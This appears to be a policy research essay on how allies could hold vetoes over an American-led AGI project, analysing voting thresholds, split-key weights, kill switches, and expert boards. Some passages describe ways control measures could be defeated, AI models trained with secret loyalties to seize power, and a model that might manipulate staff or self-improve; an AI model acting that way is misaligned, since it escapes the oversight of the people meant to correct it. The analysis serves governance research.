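In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty at the end of the same note requires only two-thirds of the "vote share". He may have left out the founding members' agreement by accident, since he says the stricter rule is meant to constrain the United States. Without that requirement, the rule's effect depends on which shares count.

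| Shares that count towards the total | Total | Two-thirds | What the US needs besides its own 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' only | 67 | 44.7 | nothing |
| Founders' and the 10 for countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | nothing |
| Founders' and the 23 on sale, if countries buy them all | 90 | 60 | 8 more |
| All equity, with every share voting | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 more |
| All equity, with only founders voting | 100 | 66.7 | all eight allies |

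If only founders' shares count, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 77.6 per cent, and needs no ally. It can act alone as long as the shares that count total 78 or less, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. The allies' power would therefore depend on who bought the equity on sale. If companies bought all of it, at most 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States could take every major decision alone. It could then amend the treaty to remove the allies' votes, without having to pressure anyone as it had pressured Britain over the bomb.

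In the last row, the same sentence of the treaty gives every ally a veto. The founders together hold 67 per cent of all equity, barely more than two-thirds. Without one ally's 1.875 per cent, the total falls to 65.1 per cent, which is less than two-thirds. Even if the stakes were unequal, the other founders could reach two-thirds without an ally only if it held no more than a third of one per cent.

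This veto would disappear as other countries bought shares. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent of the vote from the remaining 48 per cent, and it could get all of that from newcomers even if the eight founding allies all voted no.

Intelsat's formula was better drafted in this respect because it required a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, so the United States always needed another member's support. If the same rule required 12.5 extra votes under MacAskill's shares, the United States would need seven of the eight allies before anyone else joined, since six would supply only 11.25.

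### Six founders out of nine

The founders' test in the summary gives the allies stronger protection because it counts governments instead of shares. Six of the nine founders must agree, so any four can block a decision. The four allies from the intelligence-sharing group could do so on their own, as could the four chip-supplying countries. To pass anything, the United States would need five of the eight allies, which means at least one from each group.

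Nine governments can vote yes or no in 512 different combinations. A unanimity rule would pass a proposal in only one of them, while at least six governments vote yes in 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 130, or 25.4 per cent. The United States votes no in 37 of those 130, and those proposals would fail the other test, because the rest of the world can never have more than 48 per cent of the equity. The United States can therefore veto any major decision on its own, which leaves 93 combinations, or 18.2 per cent.

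These percentages would predict real votes only if each government voted yes or no at random, with equal probability. In reality, the United States would seldom propose a measure it expected to be voted down, and allies would often agree with it. The next table assumes the United States is in favour and varies the chance that each ally is too.

| Chance that each ally says yes | Six of nine agree | All nine agree |
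|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 50% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.04% | practically never |

The six-of-nine rule is much better than unanimity at separating popular proposals from unpopular ones. A sensible measure that each ally has a one in ten chance of opposing would almost always pass under the six-of-nine rule, but would fail more often than not under unanimity. An outrageous measure would fail under either rule. The United States could ignore its three most reluctant partners, so a government that wanted a favour for its vote would need three others to hold out with it.

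The table still assumes that allies decide independently, but they wouldn't. Most of them depend on American military protection and might see the same American intelligence, so a threat or a misleading briefing could move several votes at once. Allies might also refuse together, for example if the United States tried to keep most of the revenue. In both cases the fifth most willing ally casts the deciding vote.

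### Switches and keys

A president with AGI might ignore a lost vote, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding members could use. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights, divide them among the founders, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

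A mathematical technique called secret sharing could enforce such a rule. The decryption key corresponds to one point on a curve, and each founder receives a different point on it. Two points determine a straight line, but a more complicated curve can require six. Any six founders could then combine their points to work out the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

The safeguards distribute power differently from the votes. The United States would have a majority of the equity but only one key in nine, so four allies could keep the weights locked and six could unlock them over American objections. MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, each ally would have a veto over the running system, although blocking its deployment in a vote would take four. If each of the eight allies had a 1 per cent chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake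 or to extract a concession, the chance that at least one did so would be 7.7 per cent in a year and 55 per cent in ten years.

Split keys protect stored weights better than a running model. To use the model, the data centre has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them. A kill switch has a similar weakness, because if it works by sending a signal to a data centre in Texas, American engineers could cut the cable.

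The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests a design that would be harder to defeat this way. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to American data centres. The machines would run only while enough messages arrived, so cutting the cable would shut them down. Bostrom calls this "fractional veto power" because the designers can choose how many countries it takes to stop the machines. In his example it takes two-thirds. With nine countries, the data centres would need four messages to keep running, and six countries would all have to stop sending them to shut the machines down.

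The drawback is that shutdown becomes the default, so a cyberattack on the allies' communications could turn off the project in the middle of a war. An American general would probably not accept that risk. The Americans would also have physical possession of the machines and could try to replace the parts that check for messages. How long this would take them matters a great deal. Nobody has built such a system for AGI and tested it against a government.

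### A company and its host government

Bostrom proposed his switches to protect investors in a project with no intergovernmental voting. Under his open global investment model, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The United States, as host, would regulate the companies and could forbid them to release a model or to develop a more advanced one. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

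Bostrom argues that this creates "a kind of dual veto", because both the company and the host government have significant power. The company could refuse to build something for the president, and the president could refuse to let the company release something dangerous. In a government-run project, the president would not need a company's agreement. The arrangement is also close to what already exists, so it would take less time to set up than a treaty and would not require huge sums from taxpayers.

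However, Bostrom expects that fast progress may require unusually close ties between the company and the government, perhaps with officials working inside the company or a formal partnership. The closer they become, the more likely one veto is to absorb the other, in Tsebelis's sense. A government that is the company's biggest customer and can order it to put defence contracts first has many ways to change the company's position.

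Foreign governments would have influence but no veto over the company's work. They could vote their shares, though Bostrom's example caps any one country at 20 per cent and includes some shares with 1,000 votes each, which the company might allot to its founders. They could also ban the company's products at home, complain to Washington, and as a last resort seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom puts more weight on self-interest. Rich and influential people in many countries, including the United States, would own shares and would object if a president tried to take the company over. Self-interest might lead them to resist a confiscation, but it would be a less reliable protection against an abuse that made them richer.

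He accepts that an Intelsat-like project could seem more legitimate to other countries, partly because governments would cooperate officially instead of buying into a foreign company. By default, the host country would also collect most of the tax.

### Consultation without a vote

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would include allies but give them no formal vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies share the cost of building enormous computing clusters. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes partly weighted by money, and concludes that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the United States would decide and notify or consult the others.

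Intelsat's allied members had votes that counted, though nobody could outvote the United States, and the system still got built. This suggests that giving allies a vote can provide some protection against abuse without stopping a project.

Belfield expects allies to have some influence through what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could object to a decision, and if enough of them were unhappy they could leave. He adds that a project with several governments has to produce evidence and discuss it, which makes it harder for one person to take a reckless decision in secret. He considers an allied project less prone to misuse than a private or purely national one, but also the least feasible of the three.

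Allies' threat to leave would be strongest before they had spent their money. Belfield wants the clusters in the United States, protected by the American security services, so an ally that withdrew would leave its investment behind. He also suggests paying for the project in stages, deciding on each new generation of machines every one to two years. Allies could use those decisions to demand changes, but probably not to stop an abuse already under way. They might also threaten to start their own project with Dutch, Japanese and South Korean chip technology. Belfield questions how credible this threat would be, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

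### Several states that can each call a halt

Multi-sovereign proposals, at the other extreme, would give several states the means to stop AGI development without waiting for the project's managers. In one version, an international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few closely watched sites. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, powerful states could bomb the data centres, which would be placed far from cities for that reason.

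A low threshold for stopping has an advantage over MacAskill's voting rules. With nine members, three could halt the system even if the other six were protecting one another, as Hungary and Poland did in the EU. The switches would also work if someone captured the international body. But three governments could just as easily stop the project to get a larger share of the profits.

Bombing data centres would need nobody's consent, but it would be an act of war. MacAskill mentions such strikes among the threats that might persuade the United States to join an international project. Few of America's proposed partners could make this threat convincingly. Of the eight allied founders, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and its submarines carry American Trident missiles.

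## Which AGI decisions a foreign veto would stop and which it would delay

Proposals for an allied AGI project usually give allies a say in "major decisions", but a major decision can be to start something dangerous or to stop it. The table covers six decisions such a project would probably face and assumes each needs every ally's consent. The times are rough estimates.

| Decision | If nobody agrees | Time available | What one ally's veto does | What a month's delay costs |
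|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model | It keeps running | Minutes to days | Keeps the danger going | Possibly everything |
| Responding to stolen weights | The thief keeps a working copy | Hours to days | Blocks retaliation, and perhaps repairs | Copies spread beyond recall |
| Approving a larger training run | The run doesn't start | Weeks or months | Stops it | Part of the lead over rivals |
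| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | The model stays inside the project | Weeks or months | Stops it | Revenue and other benefits |
| Changing a model's principles to serve one leader | The old principles stay | No deadline | Stops it, if the allies find out | Nothing |
| Using a model for repression or coercion | No new use starts, but existing use continues | Hours to months | Stops new uses but also protects old ones | Nothing before it starts, a month of abuse afterwards |

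### Halting a dangerous model

If every ally had to consent to a halt, any one of them could keep a dangerous model running. Nobody seems to be proposing this, but a treaty could create such a power by accident. MacAskill's list of major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty includes when to deploy a model but doesn't mention withdrawing one. If withdrawal counts as a deployment decision, four founders could block it under his stricter rule, but if it is an ordinary decision, the United States alone decides whether to withdraw the model.

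The time available to act might be very short. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, discusses the possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but thinks nobody has thoroughly rebutted it. For a purely American government project, she proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. A senior colleague on duty would carry out the order and stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from a board.

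A foreign ministry could not take part in a decision that fast, but it could receive the warning. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. If allied leaders got the same warning, they could use the kill switches that MacAskill wants them to have.

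The two proposals conflict, though. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks, and she notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the president would have to send the order through someone at the project. Allies who wanted a working shutdown switch in an air-gapped building would probably need their own officers inside it.

A mistaken halt usually does much less harm than a mistaken delay, because an interrupted training run can resume from a saved copy. But withdrawing a model that hospitals and power grids already depend on could kill people too.

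### Responding to a theft

While governments discuss how to respond to a stolen model, the thief can retrain it to remove its limits and pass on more copies. Engineers would want to close the breach, change the passwords and find out what else is missing, and an honest ally would have little reason to object. But a cyberattack or military strike on the thief's data centres could start a war, perhaps one that reached Seoul or Tokyo before Washington. A veto over retaliation would therefore protect the allies, much as Britain hoped its veto over the atomic bomb would protect it.

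If a treaty treated the whole response to a theft as one decision, waiting for allies' consent would delay the repairs as well as any military action. The treaty could instead let engineers contain the theft on their own authority and require consent only for action against another country. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a special division to write response plans in advance for thefts, military threats and power grabs inside the project. Allies could argue over those plans for months without harm, as NATO governments did before giving their pilots standing orders.

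Under the Forethought draft, a country that attacks members' computers loses its good standing, and with it AI-related trade and its share of the profits. But judging who is in good standing is a major decision, so four founders could protect a country that had stolen from members if it was a valuable customer. MacAskill counts it as a drawback of an international project that more partners mean more places from which the weights could leak. It is also unclear whether weights would be safer in a single project than in several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would try harder to steal them.

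### Approving a larger training run

Here the allies' refusal leaves things as they are, and planners have months to make their case. The loss from a month's delay is easy to exaggerate, because the chips can serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime.

The project does lose part of its lead. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI partly so that the developer can stop without being overtaken, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival loses a sixth of that lead with each month of refusal, even if engineers use the month to test the model. If diplomats spent it haggling over revenue, the veto would use up time that the project was supposed to save for safety.

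His draft handles this by having the allies vote on safety rules rather than on each training run. The project would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures a developer must have in place before it builds a more capable model. Individual runs are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably approve them alone once the policy was in force. This prevents the allies from holding up every run, but they would have to rely on American officials to apply the policy honestly.

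### Deploying a model or releasing its weights

The project can usually withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that anyone has been able to download. Delaying a release of weights by a month makes outside companies and researchers wait a month, while a mistaken release is permanent, so Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports a very high threshold for releasing weights. The right threshold for ordinary deployment is less clear, because a month without a useful model might mean billions in lost revenue, and lost lives too if the model would have sped up medical research.

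A less obvious danger of blocking deployment is that the model stays with the people best placed to abuse it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use models internally, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their next generation of AI and, with nobody supervising them, gradually start using it to gain power. A veto over public release would not stop them. If the project's staff kept using the model while the allies withheld consent, the staff's advantage over everyone else, including the governments that had refused, would grow each month.

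A useful veto would therefore have to cover internal use. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training, after the main stage of training, before any internal use, and whenever a model gets access to new systems, data or computing power.

### Abuses that nobody puts to a vote

An allied veto looks ideally suited to stopping a change to a model's principles that would make it serve one leader. If an ally refuses, the old principles stay in place, and a month's delay hurts only the leader. Forethought's draft already treats limits on a model's principles as a major decision. MacAskill expects several democracies to insist on built-in checks, because each would fear losing power to the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

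But a president who wanted an AI loyal to him would be unlikely to propose it to foreign governments that could veto it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that obey. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that otherwise behaves normally. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

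Replacing soldiers with AI is hard to hide, so allies could block it if the treaty required their consent before the armed forces got the system. They couldn't block a secret loyalty this way, because the engineers who added it to a model would not ask for consent. Exclusive access doesn't need a vote either, since the people who build a model can use it before anyone else. Fewer people could warn the allies, too. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk, whereas *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that a small group with very advanced AI could stage a coup without them.

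An allied project might even make secret loyalties easier to hide, because, as Forethought argues, a single project leaves fewer independent experts who could discover them. If governments closed competing companies to create the project, the allies would gain a veto but lose the companies most able to tell them when to use it. In the same note, Forethought finds no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. MacAskill's later ideas about kill switches and split keys partly address this problem, but they would do more to deter a president from openly defying the allies than from deceiving them.

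His reply that democracies would demand checks is plausible, but much depends on which ones. Inspection seems the most useful. If allied engineers could examine the training data, the code and the usage records, they could find hidden changes and their governments could object. The treaty would also have to settle who interprets the principles. Forethought assumes that, by default, a project's governing board would decide what unclear principles mean. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to make changes through interpretation that it could not make by amendment.

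A government may also carry out repression or coercion with a model that its allies approved for something else. An ally that consented to an AI system for catching terrorists might have no vote when the police began using it on journalists. MacAskill's list does not include particular uses. His draft promises countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, and no major decision could pass without American votes. The United States could therefore block action over its own breach of that promise, as the permanent members of the Security Council can over theirs.

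Allies might not want to object. A Japanese government that felt threatened by China might welcome American coercion of China. Repression inside the United States would not directly threaten an ally, so allies might be slow to act against it. The EU's members held hearings on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland for years without voting. Allies would have more reason to act against a president who was about to stop needing them, if they realised this in time.

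### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are a good recent example for people who think vetoes mainly cause delay. Governments have discussed since 2013 what to do about these weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control. The talks come under a UN weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus.

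On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks on killer robots agreed only to work out a possible set of rules by 2028. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting full negotiations, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying, "Diplomats are very slow." AI was already advancing much faster by 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse noted that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Its predecessor, released only months earlier, had scored 2 per cent.

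The comparison with the weapons talks is a little unfair to an allied project. Russia has a veto in those talks, while the positions of America's closest allies would be much closer to each other. Writing new rules for the whole world also takes longer than applying existing ones, as NATO did when it invoked Article 5 in only a day.

The consensus rule in Geneva lets any country block limits on the weapons. Countries can keep developing them while the talks continue, so delay benefits those that oppose limits, which included the United States. If the convention had instead banned the weapons until every country agreed to allow them, they would have stayed illegal throughout the same 13 years of talks. Delay protects people when the default is not to proceed, and a foreign veto would make that the default for AGI training runs, deployment and military use.

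This protection is limited, because an ally's veto can hold up only the project it applies to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and races only because it expects the others to. If this is right, a Dutch refusal to approve an American training run achieves little unless Washington and Beijing can each verify that the other has stopped too. Without that verification, the delay may only change which country builds superintelligence first.

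They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the normal economy. That looks doubtful now, because the companies closest to AGI sell their models to the public, and a data centre that runs those models for customers could also be used to train a successor.

### Eight allies who make mistakes

Suppose eight allies judge each American proposal independently. Each refuses a sound proposal 5 per cent of the time and an abusive one 30 per cent of the time. The second figure is low because an abusive proposal would probably come with a respectable explanation. The chance that all eight accept a sound proposal is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, so a rule that lets any one ally block a proposal would stop about 34 per cent of sound proposals.

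| Refusals needed to block | Sound proposals blocked | Abusive proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 94% |
| 2 | 6% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 19% |

MacAskill's rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree, corresponds to the last row because four allies must object to block something the United States wants. The rule would easily stop an abuse that nearly every ally recognised, but it would let through about four out of five of these better-disguised ones.

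The best row depends on how common abuses are and how much harm they do. If one proposal in a hundred is abusive, letting one ally's refusal block a proposal, instead of requiring two, blocks about 140 more sound proposals for each additional abuse it stops. That isn't worth it to prevent a rigged contract, but it could be well worth it to prevent a permanent dictatorship if the 140 mistakes only delay things that the project can propose again. However, the president can also propose an abuse again. If the allies judged each attempt afresh, an abuse with a 6 per cent chance of getting past a single-ally veto would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

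Requiring every ally's consent for a halt, however, could block necessary shutdowns. If all eight allies had to consent to an emergency shutdown, and each independently wrongly refused 5 per cent of the time, about a third of necessary shutdowns would fail. If any one ally could order a shutdown, and each independently noticed the danger only 30 per cent of the time, 94 per cent would go ahead.

A single-ally veto blocks so many sound proposals even though every ally in the example is honest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and who all want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Their estimates of the benefit contain random errors. The most optimistic member decides whether the action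 is taken, so harm becomes more likely as the group grows, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

If each member can instead block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. MacAskill called this the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). Under the same model, if a proposal's true benefit equals one standard deviation of the allies' errors in estimating it, at least one of eight well-meaning allies would veto it 75 per cent of the time.

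One remedy is for an ally to remember that its veto is decisive only if the seven other governments found the proposal acceptable, which is some evidence that the ally is mistaken. In one version of the model with four members, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a member should act alone only if its estimate is a standard deviation above zero, and a member with a veto should be equally reluctant to use it. They also suggest pooling evidence, or holding a majority vote and accepting the result.

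All of this would reduce needless vetoes, but it could be bad advice if the president is deceptive. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An ally that deferred to the majority might drop the one objection that mattered.

The protection is weaker if the allies share their sources of information. If all eight relied on the same American briefing and always reached the same conclusion, they would act as one ally, blocking 5 per cent of sound proposals and 30 per cent of abusive ones, whatever the threshold. If they did this half the time, a single-ally veto would stop 62 per cent of abuses instead of 94 per cent. American pressure would also weaken the protection. If threats cut each ally's chance of refusing an abuse from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, a single-ally veto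 would stop 57 per cent of abuses and a two-ally veto only 19 per cent.

Pooling evidence therefore helps only if the allies have some evidence of their own. One ally that tests the model itself, or doesn't depend on American troops, may add more protection than several that run no tests and depend on those troops.

### Four designs, and how to misuse them

The simplest way to treat stopping and starting differently is to let any member halt the system but require several to agree before it resumes. Hastings-Woodhouse applies this idea within the project, where a lone engineer could stop a run but only a supermajority of the board could restart it. She worries about saboteurs who pretend to be concerned about safety, and would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour. Governments could misuse the power to halt more effectively than engineers, because an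 ally could stop the system just before a deadline and ask for more computing power in return for its vote to resume. A treaty could let a lone member's halt run for, say, three days and require a second member to extend it. It could also exempt models in essential public use, but this would leave some dangerous models running.

Vetoes could lapse after a set time, as some of Europe's did in Intelsat after sixty days. For a repair or a safety update, a 48-hour veto would give an ally time to point out a mistake but not to win major concessions. Lapsing vetoes protect poorly against abuse, because a president who wanted an AI loyal to him could wait for the veto to expire. He could also label an ordinary deployment as a safety update to get the shorter period. Lapsing vetoes make sense for corrections that the project can reverse, but they make very little sense for releasing weights.

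Emergency powers with a later review would let the project's managers act at once and answer to the allies afterwards, as NATO's secretary general did with his delegated authority over Kosovo. A leader could misuse these powers by declaring an emergency whenever he expected to lose a vote, and by the time the allies reviewed his actions, he might be too powerful for the review to matter. One reason to worry is the finding that domestic vetoes do little against torture during violent dissent, which is when leaders can most easily declare emergencies. A narrower version would let managers halt, isolate or restrict a system without the allies' consent, but never put it to a new use. A president could still abuse this power by cutting off the allies' access, so restrictions should apply to everyone equally.

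The remaining design is to make permissions expire unless the allies renew them. This deals with approved uses that turn into abuses, because the allies can end a permission by withholding consent and don't need to assemble a majority against it. But each renewal is a new chance to demand favours, as Orbán showed with the EU's sanctions. Honest mistakes also add up over repeated renewals. At the error rates above, if any one ally could block renewal, a sound permission that needed renewing every six months would have only a 19 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. If it took two refusals to block renewal, the chance would be 79 per cent. The more a country's economy came to depend on the system, the less believable any threat to switch it off would be, so the votes might become a formality.

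Russia ended several UN inspections by vetoing their renewal. An AGI treaty would therefore work better if permissions expired unless renewed, while inspections continued without renewal. Under the Iran snapback, by contrast, the panel of experts could lapse.

Forethought's draft also puts a time limit on the treaty. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought argues that people would design better institutions after more thought and with AGI's help. The draft does not specify what happens if members fail to agree. Intelsat's temporary terms continued, which benefited the United States. After five years with AGI, the Americans might care even less about reaching a new agreement.

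### A pause agreed in advance

Governments could also decide on the delay before anyone knows whom it will hurt. A research note in Forethought's series proposes that the United States commit to pausing frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts judges that AI has crossed a defined capability threshold. During that month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on the problems that very rapid progress would cause. Allies could not veto the pause or prolong it on their own, which avoids holdouts. But they would also have no power to stop anything, and the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

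A month is a very short time to write treaties. The weapons talks covered a narrower subject and took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. Supporters hope that negotiators would do most of the work beforehand and that AI would help with the rest. A visible emergency might also help negotiators focus, though it would make every clause more consequential.

The pause makes sense only if the United States is more than a month ahead, or if its rivals verifiably stop as well. A government could avoid the pause by pressuring the experts to find that AI had not yet reached the threshold. A rival could also spend the month trying to steal the model weights. Forethought itself is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

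### Experts in place of governments

Some decisions in the table are mostly technical, and foreign governments have no special expertise in them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give these decisions to a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would empower the board to approve or forbid larger training runs and new internal uses of a model. Before each checkpoint, developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue, but only a simple majority for reversible, lower-risk matters.

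A board like this could meet within hours, would have no revenue to bargain over, and would understand the evidence better than most foreign ministers. But it might not give approval quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a watertight safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Finding members would also be hard, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

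The board's weak point is its independence. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from the same party. These rules would slow down a president who wanted to fill the board with loyalists, but with a friendly Senate he could still choose people who shared his views. In Tsebelis's terms, he would have absorbed the board. He could not absorb a Japanese veto this way, because he does not nominate Japan's prime minister.

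Hastings-Woodhouse also gives the board no say in how AI is used strategically, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and she leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her report. Her board could therefore stop an unsafe model, but it would have no authority to act if a president used a safe model against his opponents. Requiring allies' consent would be more useful in that case. Allies could also nominate some of the experts, if Congress were willing to give foreign nominees legal power over an American project.
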